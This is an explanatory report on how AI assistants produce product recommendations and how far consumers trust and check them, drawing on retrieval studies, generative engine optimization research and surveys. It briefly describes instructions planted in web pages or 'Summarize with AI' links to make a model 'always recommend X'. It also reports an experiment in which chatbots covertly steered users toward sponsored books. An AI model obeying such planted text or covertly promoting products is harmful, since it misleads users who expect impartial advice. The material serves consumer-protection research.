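# Trust in AI answers to consumer questions, and false consensus from manipulated sources

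## How an assistant produces a product recommendation

People increasingly ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude which product to buy or whether one is safe, or they read the summary that a search engine generates above its links. Either way, they get an AI answer, which is text that a language model writes for that one question, usually from web pages the assistant has just looked up. Sellers write many of those pages and can pay for others, so several pages may agree only because one company wrote or paid for them all. This is false consensus, agreement that looks like independent confirmation but comes from one origin or from coordination. How much people should trust an AI answer depends in part on how the assistant produces it.

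Using AI to find information is now common in the US. Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organization, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use AI chatbots, 42% use them to search for information and 60% read AI summaries at the top of search results. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used a chatbot. The question's wording has since changed, but "ever used" is the looser test, so the growth is probably real. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the report on the same survey, found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults.

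British figures are similar. The consumer organization Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025 for *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* and found that 51% used AI tools to search for products, services and advice. Only 24% did so at least a few times a week, while 82% used an ordinary search engine that often. Use of chatbots for any purpose was higher by late 2026, when the regulator Ofcom found that 64% of adults had used one in the previous six months, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

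None of these percentages counts shoppers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations, a small share of the conversations on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

### From the question to the pages

When someone asks "What is the best office chair?", an assistant may answer without searching the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Without a search, the model answers from what it learned in training.

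When the assistant does search, it rarely sends the user's own words. OpenAI gives the example of someone in San Francisco who asks for good restaurants nearby. ChatGPT may search for "top restaurants San Francisco", or for vegan restaurants there if its saved memory includes that the user is vegan. Google's guide for website owners calls its version "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at once. For example, a question about a weedy lawn also produces searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. For the chair, the searches might include "best ergonomic office chair 2026" and "office chair lower back pain review", perhaps with a brand name that the user never typed.

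Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about US home internet service to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini and logged the searches the models ran. They used the API, the connection that providers offer to software developers. ChatGPT's model split each question into about four short queries and kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. It also wrote different queries each time, with an overlap of under 3% between two runs on the same day.

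Each search returns candidate pages. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*. The system scores each page for relevance to the query and places the top *k* in the model's context, which is the text the model can use as it writes. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation. A chair review ranked just below the cutoff contributes nothing to the answer, but a slight increase in its score can bring it in, even if the chair itself has not changed.

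In Chen and Koudas's logs, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages it ranked first and under 4% of those it ranked 11th to 20th. It cited only pages that its own search had returned.

The ranking also differs from the one a person would see on a search engine. Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were absent from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, though about half came from websites that did appear there. In the same study, 93% of the pages Gemini cited were also missing from Google's top 50, even though the model had Google Search attached. Google states that the AI features in its search engine rely on its core ranking systems, which would suggest a closer match. However, Gemini's API and Google's AI summaries are different products, so Google's statement and the study's finding may both be right.

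These numbers come from small models accessed through an API, which consumers do not use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's website and its API moments apart, and the two shared only 12% of the web domains they displayed. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to the consumer product. Their API data does show the same narrowing from many pages to a few, with search returning about 37 pages per question and the answer citing about three.

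### What the model adds, and what it takes from the pages

Retrieved pages supply information that changes or that the model never learned, such as this month's price, a newly released chair, or a reviewer's complaint about the armrests. A good deal of information also comes from the model's training. The inputs to product selection listed in OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* include responses that the model generates before it considers any new search results.

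Chen and Koudas tried to measure how much the model's memory contributes. When ChatGPT named a brand that the question had not mentioned, the brand did not appear on any cited page in 46% of cases. Some of those names may have come from pages the model retrieved but did not cite, so the figure does not isolate the effect of memory. A second test provides stronger evidence. The researchers gave the model product profiles with fixed facts and told it that the brand names were random and carried no information. The same profile reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and in 39% under another.

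Search results appear to matter more for obscure products. In a second market, business software from small vendors, ChatGPT's model without search named the vendors under study for only 2–16% of questions. When an answer cited a third-party page that named a vendor, the odds that the answer also named that vendor were about 40 times higher, compared with about four times higher for large internet providers. If the same holds for chairs, a famous manufacturer can get into the answer on reputation, while an unknown one depends on what the search finds, which includes pages that the manufacturer or its agents wrote.

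Some seller information reaches the assistant without a web search. OpenAI names Target, Best Buy and Wayfair among the retailers that have connected to its product-discovery system, and ChatGPT already has catalogue data from merchants on the shopping platform Shopify. ChatGPT also condenses public reviews into summaries and generates labels such as "Budget-friendly". OpenAI does not verify the reviews, and it warns that the labels are not guarantees.

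The model then writes the answer, and assistants differ in how they word recommendations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took 117 product questions that real users had asked chatbots and submitted each one three times from the Netherlands in September 2026. When an answer recommended a product, ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference 79% of the time, Gemini 7%, and Google's AI Overviews (its search summaries) 2%. For the best phone camera, the AI Overview called one phone "widely rated as the best overall", while ChatGPT wrote "my pick right now is" and named another.

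ChatGPT linked to at least one source in 276 of 351 answers, and Gemini did so about as often. The recommended products often change when the same question is asked again. The researchers measured the overlap between repeated answers by dividing the number of products that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The overlap was 18% for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These are minimum figures, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

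### Four parties to one answer

The office chair question comes from Wen and colleagues, who use it to show who has a stake in the answer. The user wants neutral advice. The platform, here OpenAI, wants to give a good answer. A retailer, which they call ErgoChair, wants visibility and sales, so it hires a specialist firm to get its products into the answer.

The platform's position is mixed because it also needs income. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for users on its free plan and its cheaper "Go" plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the adverts are labelled, appear below the response and do not influence its content. OpenAI also states that its product results are not adverts. Outsiders cannot inspect the systems, so they cannot currently verify these claims.

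The specialist firm does generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that assistants mention or recommend something. GEO grew out of search engine optimization, the older practice of getting a page to rank well on Google. Wen and colleagues divide the work between two pieces of text. One has to resemble the questions people are likely to ask, so that the search step retrieves it, and the other has to move the product up the answer once the model reads it. Commercial GEO firms use language models to draft text for many versions of a question, post it on the client's website and outside platforms such as Reddit, and query the assistants repeatedly to see whether they name the client more often.

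Much of what sellers do to get cited by assistants can be honest. A chair maker that publishes the price, seat-height range and warranty terms on a clearly titled page helps both the assistant and the buyer. Some evidence suggests that such measures work. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and found that assistants more often cited those whose title and paragraphs matched the questions people ask. They found no reliable benefit from tricks that consultants often recommend, such as blocks of frequently asked questions or special markup. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran 252,000 trials in which a model had two sources that differed in a single respect. Relevance to the topic and position in the list had the most effect on which source the model cited first. A stated price and a recent date helped consistently, and formatting had little effect.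 The authors work for Sprinklr, a software vendor, but the finding on formatting does not obviously help the company sell its products.

Deceptive GEO has the same goal but drops the requirement to be truthful. According to Wen and colleagues, its tactics include fabricated statistics, fake endorsements and instructions aimed at the model, such as "always recommend X". They also cite a Microsoft report of companies hiding such instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. In the chair example, a seller might commission ten review blogs that all rank ErgoChair first and are made to look independent of one another. Google treats mass-producing pages for every variant of a query as spam when the main purpose is to manipulate its AI responses. It also tells site owners that inauthentic "mentions" around the web help less than they might think because its systems block spam, though it has an obvious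 interest in site owners believing this.

A paid review may not fit clearly into either category, because it can get every specification right and still conceal who paid for it. Wen and colleagues point out that commercial optimization often works through accurate content that breaks no platform rule, so a filter for falsehoods would miss it.

### The same question on a results page

A search engine answers the query "best office chair" with a list of results, such as a magazine's test, a retailer's category page, a forum thread and a manufacturer's site. Each result names its source, and US consumer-protection rules require clear labels on paid adverts. The user can see that the sources are rivals, discount those with something to sell, and decide which to open. An AI assistant makes most of these choices before the user sees the answer, and it may present a seller's claim in the same tone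 as a laboratory measurement.

Ranked lists have flaws too. Wen and colleagues compared Amazon's ranking with a language model's answer for "ergonomic gaming chair" and found that Amazon's ranking largely reflected sales, reviews and sponsored placement, while the model's answer put lumbar support and long-term comfort first. A buyer with a bad back might reasonably prefer the model's answer. People also compare search results less than a list allows. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults through March 2025 and found that users clicked a search result in only 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview.

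On pages with an AI Overview, the figure fell to 8%, and users clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on these pages in 26% of visits, compared with 16% for pages without an overview. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. But the data are observational, and the questions that trigger an overview may be ones people ask when they only need a short answer.

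Citations let anyone who doubts the chair recommendation open the links, as they could with a list of search results. Wen and colleagues grant that citations help, but object that they show only the selected material. A results page still lists the runners-up further down, but when an AI answer cites three pages out of 26, a user who opens every link cannot see the other 23 or find out whether they favoured a different chair.

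## Trust, reliance and calibration

People who read an AI answer usually have to decide what to do with it without having seen most of the pages behind it. Researchers who study such decisions distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the belief that an assistant or its answer is accurate, competent or impartial. Reliance is behaviour, in this case whether the reader follows, checks or ignores the answer.

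Suppose two people ask an assistant which carbon monoxide alarm to buy. The first thinks chatbots often make things up, but buys the recommended alarm because the shop closes in ten minutes. The second thinks the assistant is nearly always right, but checks the safety certificate of any alarm before buying it. If the recommended alarm turns out to have no certificate, only the first person will have bought it, despite trusting the assistant less.

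The usual starting point for this distinction is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with autopilots, factory controls and similar machines. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. In their model, beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to use it. Whether the person then uses it also depends on time, effort and workload. They cite a 1993 experiment in which, surprisingly, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for the others.

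Surveys of chatbot users also suggest that trust and reliance are only loosely connected. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent users, mostly students. Of these, 37% agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers, and 67% agreed that they double-check before acting on them. The two replies were effectively uncorrelated (0.01). When Pyae dropped five people who had given the same reply to every item, the correlation became −0.12, so people who trust chatbots more may be slightly less likely to check. The replies are also self-reported, and some people who say they check may not. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but still relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to asking a person.

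### Accuracy, competence and impartiality

People can trust an assistant in one respect and not in another. In the alarm example, trust in accuracy is the belief that the answer's statements about the alarm are true. Trust in competence is the belief that the assistant can do this kind of job, such as finding and comparing the alarms on sale. Trust in impartiality is the belief that it chose the alarm to benefit the buyer rather than a seller.

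Lee and See similarly distinguish a machine's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They add that people infer one from another, for instance the designers' intentions from the machine's performance. This inference is risky with product advice, because a paid recommendation can get every specification right.

### Calibration and discrimination

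Lee and See wanted trust in automation to be appropriate, not necessarily high. They describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted the navigation system too much and, after it malfunctioned, let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who trusted automated controllers too little, rejected them and lost the benefits.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See took the term from earlier work on automation and added two properties. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts an excellent assistant and a poor one about equally has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A buyer with high specificity might trust an assistant about a chair's dimensions but not about today's price,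 or trust it less when it has not searched the web.

In its simplest form, calibration means that people's average confidence in an AI assistant's answers matches the assistant's average accuracy. If they think it is right 80% of the time and it is, they are calibrated on average, but they may still have no idea which answers are wrong. Discrimination, which is closely related to Lee and See's resolution, is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It shows in behaviour when people follow right answers more often than wrong ones. Following a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

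Users can look perfectly calibrated on average and still follow most of an assistant's wrong answers. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and its users' confidence averages 80%. If they follow 90% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, they follow 72 right answers and 17 wrong ones.

The table compares these users with three other groups. A good decision means following a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

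| Users | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 72 | 17 | 75 |
| More suspicious of every answer | 56 | 13 | 63 |
| Better at spotting wrong answers | 72 | 8 | 84 |
| Follow everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The suspicious users are 20 percentage points less likely to follow any answer, right or wrong, so they avoid four errors but reject 16 good answers. That is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as missing a good one, which may be true for a carbon monoxide alarm but probably not for a kettle. Users who are better at telling right answers from wrong ones avoid nine errors without losing any good answers.

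Users who follow every answer also do better than the original group, who reject eight right answers to catch three wrong ones. It may therefore be sensible for people who cannot tell good answers from bad to follow them all, even though this produces the most overreliance. Counting the wrong answers people followed is not enough to judge whether they behaved foolishly.

Real experiments produce similar patterns. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which high-school graduates saw an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 74% of the right ones and 58% of the wrong ones.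 Those who saw arguments for and against it accepted 68% and 47%.

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive without being informative. Their results are slightly more favorable than that, since these explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. Only two-sided explanations both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each group of 25 people judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so the fall in acceptance of wrong answers, from 54% to 47%, could be due to chance.

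### How researchers measure trust and reliance

The simplest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses one in which people rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is deceptive", "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system". An average of such ratings mixes beliefs about the system's motives and accuracy with familiarity. Someone who thinks an assistant is accurate but suspects that sellers influence it could get a middling score.

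Researchers also sometimes draw conclusions about behaviour from attitudes. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, classes one participant's remark, "I kind of blindly trust it", as overreliance. The remark is evidence of trust, but whether the participant over-relied on the chatbot depends on what they did when it was wrong.

Measures of behaviour avoid this problem but have others. Agreement is the share of decisions that match the assistant's advice, including those where the person would have made the same choice anyway. The switch fraction excludes those cases. Researchers ask for an answer before showing the advice and, when the two differ, measure how often the person changes to the assistant's answer. For numerical questions, they can use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the advice as a share of the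 initial gap. If a buyer thinks a fair price is £200, the assistant suggests £300 and the buyer settles on £250, the weight is 0.5. Both measures rise when people follow advice, whether it is good or bad. Both also require an initial answer, and many shoppers ask an assistant because they don't have one.

One measure of reliance counts how often people follow wrong advice, which requires questions with known answers. Someone who rejects all advice gets a perfect score unless researchers also count how often people reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance. The usual count of followed errors also includes people who held the same wrong view before they saw the advice, so the assistant may not have misled them.

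A newer pair of measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out as formulas, deals with this by leaving out cases of initial agreement:

- Relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the right answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the assistant was right.
- Relative self-reliance = times the person kept the right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the assistant was wrong.

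Someone who always switches scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. Discrimination therefore shows up as high scores on both.

All of these behavioural measures suit a single decision better than a conversation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people may accept part of a chatbot's answer, reject another part and change their minds over several exchanges. A shopper might adopt the assistant's shortlist, ignore its top recommendation and accept its claim that lumbar support matters most, which makes it hard to say whether the shopper switched. Records of real conversations do not resolve this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they contain what users typed next but mostly not what they believed or later decided.

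### What models know and what people think they know

The best-known measurement of both calibration and discrimination for chatbot answers comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers before it writes one, and users do not normally see them. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen answer and had it write an explanation. They then showed people the question and the explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. This let them compare the model's confidence and the readers' confidence with whether the answers were correct.

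Researchers recruited 301 people in the US, each of whom judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people saw explanations in the models' normal style.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into bands by stated confidence and computed

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

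where nₘ is the number of answers in band m and N is the total. This expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and 0 is perfect. It is stricter than comparing two overall averages, because overconfidence in one band cannot cancel underconfidence in another. For discrimination they used the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

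| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities distinguished them much better. People also clearly overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. With GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap nearly closed, but people were just as poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

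In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 people explanations that varied in length and expressed certainty. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer the model gave a low probability. In this subset, people's AUC, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. The true gain may be smaller, because this was a simulation and the researchers tuned the cut-offs for low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data.

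Even then, participants' own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, but the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. They lacked the knowledge to improve on an answer they doubted. In the invented example, rejecting a wrong answer counted as a good decision, but a shopper who rejects a bad recommendation still has to find a better product.

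The study probably exaggerates how far people overestimate chatbots in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger set of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Participants could not have known that these questions were unusually hard. The models are also several generations old, and they answered from memory without searching the web.

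How well models' confidence reflects their reliability is in dispute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the models it tested were generally overconfident, with no clear difference in confidence between their right and wrong answers. Reporting such confidence accurately would not help users much. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different models and perhaps different ways of measuring confidence.

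### Why accuracy has no single figure

Measuring calibration means comparing people's confidence with the assistant's true accuracy. The invented assistant's accuracy was 80%, but real assistants have no single accuracy because it varies with the model, the topic and the question.

In September 2025, Which? put 40 common consumer questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools. Their scores, published that November, ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, an AI search engine. ChatGPT scored 64%, Microsoft's Copilot 68%, Gemini 69% and Google's AI Overviews 70%.

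Which? calculated these scores by combining experts' marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes warnings to consult a professional where needed. The scores are therefore not percentages of right answers, since a tool could gain marks for the clarity of a wrong answer or lose them for leaving a needed warning out of an accurate one. Google showed an AI Overview for only 28 of the questions, so that score covers fewer topics. The total of 228 answers works out at one per tool per question, which makes differences of a point or two meaningless.

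The ranking also changed with the subject. According to *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin's Which? article on the same test, AI Overviews did better than Gemini on legal and health questions, but worse on money, travel and consumer rights. Results on a single question could also differ from the overall ranking. When asked how to invest a "£25k annual Isa allowance", ChatGPT and Copilot missed that the limit for this British tax-free savings account was £20,000. Meta AI, which ranked last overall, corrected the mistake.

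In a newer test in 2026, Which? put 15 personal finance questions to the free versions of five tools. This time it published a separate mark for accuracy, which ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. Overall scores ranged from 60% to 68%, and Perplexity fell from first place to joint last. The questions and the marking scheme had both changed, so the fall does not show that Perplexity got worse. All the tools tended to do better on simple questions, such as how to pay off debt. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist, and none of the others gave the right rates.

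Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI reported different results from its own tests with web search switched on. Both objections are reasonable and support the view that no single score describes an assistant. The accuracy score is an average of marks out of 20, so 58% does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. An answer that is mostly right but omits an important exception might get 12 out of 20, and the omission could cost some readers money without affecting others.

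Product recommendations are even harder to score. An expert can check whether an alarm has a safety certificate or what a chair costs, but the best office chair depends on the buyer's back, budget and desk. Calibration in the strict sense applies only to the parts of a recommendation that someone can check. Which? described a "worrying mismatch" between the quality of answers in its first test and the trust people reported in its survey. It may be right, but comparing the percentage of people who trust AI with an average mark for answers cannot show whether people trust the answers too much, because the two figures measure different things.

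## Do people take the answer to be neutral?

Someone who asks an assistant for the best office chair and gets one name may take it as the answer any well-informed person would give. Much of the worry about sellers influencing assistants is based on the idea that people do this. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, argue that users come to see a chatbot as impartial and authoritative, and that companies can then exploit their trust.

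The idea that people take AI answers to be neutral combines three claims: users think no seller shaped the answer, they think it sums up what is known, and they act on it without checking. One of these can be true of a person when the others are not, just as trust and reliance can occur separately.

### Do people think no seller shaped the answer?

In its September 2025 survey, Which? asked 2,092 users of AI search tools separate questions about trust and independence. 47% trusted the results to a reasonable or great extent, but only 30% thought the tools were independent or unbiased to that extent. At least 17% therefore trusted the results without being equally confident that the tools were unbiased. On the question about independence, 14% said they did not know. Which? takes the remaining 55% as a sign of scepticism, but that group includes people who thought the tools were unbiased "to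 some extent" as well as people who thought they were not unbiased at all.

A newer survey, Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, asked about companies directly. The polling firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK bank customers in April 2026 for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. More than six in ten were highly concerned that AI in financial services would recommend what benefits companies rather than the customer. "Highly concerned" meant 5, 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, so it included people just above the midpoint. More than half of the respondents were highly concerned about each of 11 risks, out of 12 listed. People evidently accept that AI might favor companies when someone suggests it, but they may not think of it while reading an answer.

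At least one survey seems to point the other way. In Cint's *AI*, a market-research survey of about 1,000 people each in the UK and the US in early 2026, 46% agreed that they trusted their AI to give them objective information, and about a quarter disagreed. An article in the trade publication MediaPost, *Consumers Turn To AI For Advice, Less For Management*, reported this as a belief that AI services provide "unbiased and objective information", but the survey's statement did not contain the word "unbiased".

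| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | UK users of AI search tools | Whether the tools are independent or unbiased | 30% to a reasonable or great extent |
| Cint | UK and US adults, including non-users | "I trust my AI to give me objective information" | 46% agreed |
| Yonder/FCA | UK adults who have used AI | Whether more AI in managing money would give them "more unbiased information" | 21% agreed |
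| Yonder/FCA | UK bank customers | Concern that AI will recommend what benefits companies | Over 60% highly concerned |

The wording probably explains much of the gap between 30% and 46%. Cint asked about "my AI", and people tend to rate a tool they use more highly than AI tools in general. In the Which? survey, 70–72% of people who used ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot trusted that tool a fair amount or a lot, compared with the 47% who had reasonable or great trust in AI search tools generally. "Objective" can also mean little more than "factual". Cint's examples of questions with objective answers are when Henri Matisse died and how many people live in Scarsdale, New York. Someone could trust an assistant to answer both correctly and still doubt its advice on which chair to buy.

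The 21% in the FCA survey is also easy to misread, because the question was whether AI would give people *more* unbiased information. Someone who thinks they already get unbiased information could reasonably say no. Still, all four results suggest that most people don't firmly believe assistants are impartial.

People who say in a survey that AI answers can be biased may still not suspect bias in a particular conversation. Salvi and colleagues tested this with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books, who chose a book to receive after the study. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When they instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61% of its users chose one, compared with 22% of people using a search page that placed those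 books near the top.

Only 22% of the people the chatbot had tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, 15% noticed, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell to 41%. Without that instruction, the people who noticed bias identified the promoted books with 80% accuracy. Most of the others apparently never wondered whether the chatbot was promoting anything.

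The experiment may overstate how unsuspecting people are when they shop. The book was free, and participants may have seen no reason for a chatbot in a university study to sell them one. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) reports a usability test of a product-advice chatbot with seven participants. One saw no "agenda or narrative" in the answers, but two others suggested that a commercial version might steer them towards more expensive products.

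### Do people think it sums up what is known?

The surveys had no question about how much of the available evidence people think an answer covers. The best material on this comes from *Exploring consumers' search behaviours* (2025), for which the research company Thinks Insight & Strategy interviewed 58 people in the UK who used AI assistants to look things up. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, commissioned the research for an investigation into Google.

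Interviewees tended to use assistants for tasks that would otherwise take many pages and clicks, such as planning a holiday or comparing products. Several described the result as a digest of many sources. One man called AI summaries "a summation of information from a variety of sources". Another said ChatGPT "knows to look for those comparisons" and will find and compare websites and studies. This overstates the range of sources, since assistants usually cite only a few of the pages they retrieve.

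Not everyone found a summary of many sources more reliable. One regular user trusted Google's results more than ChatGPT's because he could choose which sources to open, "whereas with ChatGPT, I am presented with aggregated information from various sources". A young woman had stopped using AI summaries to choose restaurants because she thought they reflected only the latest one to three reviews and missed the disagreement among older ones. She may have been wrong about that, but she was judging the summaries by how much evidence they covered.

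Other interviewees treated the assistant more like an adviser with its own view. A man looking for work asked ChatGPT for the best graphic design agencies in London and then for the ones it would recommend to a junior designer. He valued it as a "second opinion" and said he would research the agencies himself afterwards.

The FCA survey adds some indirect evidence. Among people who had used AI, 71% trusted it to give useful guidance, but only 27% trusted it to admit when it does not know something, and 23% trusted it to avoid giving misleading information. Most users, then, probably don't take an answer to be a full account of what is known. They seem to expect it to be useful but incomplete or partly wrong, though not necessarily because a seller influenced the sources.

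### Do people act on it without checking?

Yonder/FCA asked 630 people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product what they did next, and most said they checked the answer. The chart for this question covers six products, and respondents could apparently choose several replies.

| Product | Compared the advice with other information | Followed the suggestion | Ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
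| Current accounts | 72% | 22% | 2% |
| Savings accounts | 75% | 22% | 4% |
| Home insurance | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Vehicle insurance | 75% | 14% | 3% |
| Shares, funds and other investments | 78% | 18% | 6% |
| Credit cards | 62% | 25% | 3% |

These figures may understate the share of people who followed the AI's suggestion. Someone who compared the recommended savings account with two others and then opened it might have ticked only "compared". Few people ignored the advice entirely, so it probably affected many decisions not counted as following it. The figures for each product also come from only part of the 630, and people are unusually careful about money.

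Some of the checks people describe would not reveal a seller's influence. In the Which? survey, 55% of users said they ask follow-up questions to a reasonable or great extent to get better results, and 23% said they often or always compare one AI tool's answer with another's. A follow-up question can expose a misunderstanding, but the same assistant answers it, possibly from the same pages. A second assistant may find pages the same seller paid for. The interviewees who checked ChatGPT's answers on Google were mostly worried about invented facts, and looking for the original source is a sensible way to catch those.

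In a survey of 5,020 UK adults for OnePoll's *Trust, Truth and the Algorithm*, 27% said they read only the AI summary at the top of search results.

Records of what people did suggest much less checking. In the March 2025 browsing data described earlier, people clicked a source in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to a page with a summary. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), researchers calculated this figure from the web addresses that participants visited, which included 68,879 different Google searches. In April they ran the same searches again, and 12,593 produced a summary. They counted a click on a source if the next address a person had visited matched one of the first three links in the summary.

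The summaries usually gave readers sources to click, and 88% cited at least three. The median summary was only 67 words long, which leaves little room to explain why one product is better than another.

The surveys count people, while the browsing data count visits, so a 1% click rate doesn't mean that only 1% of people check and the rest are lying in surveys. Suppose someone sees 50 AI summaries in a month, 49 about recipes, opening hours and football, and one about boilers. They open a source only for the boiler. They can truthfully tell a pollster that they compare AI's advice on big purchases with other information, even though the log shows a click on only 2% of their visits.

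The log also doesn't record many ways of checking. A person might read the other results without opening them, run another search, or ask a heating engineer the next day, and Pew Research Center counted none of these as a click on a source. People who didn't click may not have relied on the summary either, since they may not have read it. In Thinks Insight & Strategy's January 2025 survey of 4,000 people for four UK regulators, *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025), only 5% said they always read AI summaries in search results, while 39% said they sometimes did and 14% said they never did.

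Self-reports, by contrast, may overstate checking, because people want to seem careful and those who remember checking an answer about a pension may forget the many small purchases they did not check. The two kinds of evidence also cover different countries, years and subjects. Together they make it likely that people rarely check routine answers and often check answers about expensive purchases, but the evidence is not enough to estimate how often people check before buying something like a £40 kettle.

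### Why an answer can seem neutral

One proposed reason is the answer's form. Unlike a page of search results, it doesn't show competing sources side by side, so the reader sees disagreement between them only if the answer mentions it.

Readers also can't see the seller, because a claim that a chair maker paid for appears without the maker's logo or a sales pitch. In the e-book experiment, people noticed promotion more often when the chatbot didn't try to hide it, which suggests that they respond to visible signs of selling. Tone may matter too. One participant in the small usability test was reassured that the chatbot "didn't try telling me what a wonderful choice I made".

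Another explanation is that people judge something to be objective because a machine produced it, a mental shortcut that the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls the "machine heuristic". A computer seems to just process information, without a salesperson's commission or favorites. People who rely on this shortcut overlook those who built the machine and those who wrote the pages it uses.

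Only 30% of users in the Which? survey were reasonably confident that AI search tools are unbiased, which does not fit well with a strong version of this theory. But people use mental shortcuts mainly when they are not thinking hard, and a survey question about bias makes them think about bias. The e-book experiment does not settle the matter either, because its participants may have assumed that a machine has no interests, or they may have seen nothing suspicious.

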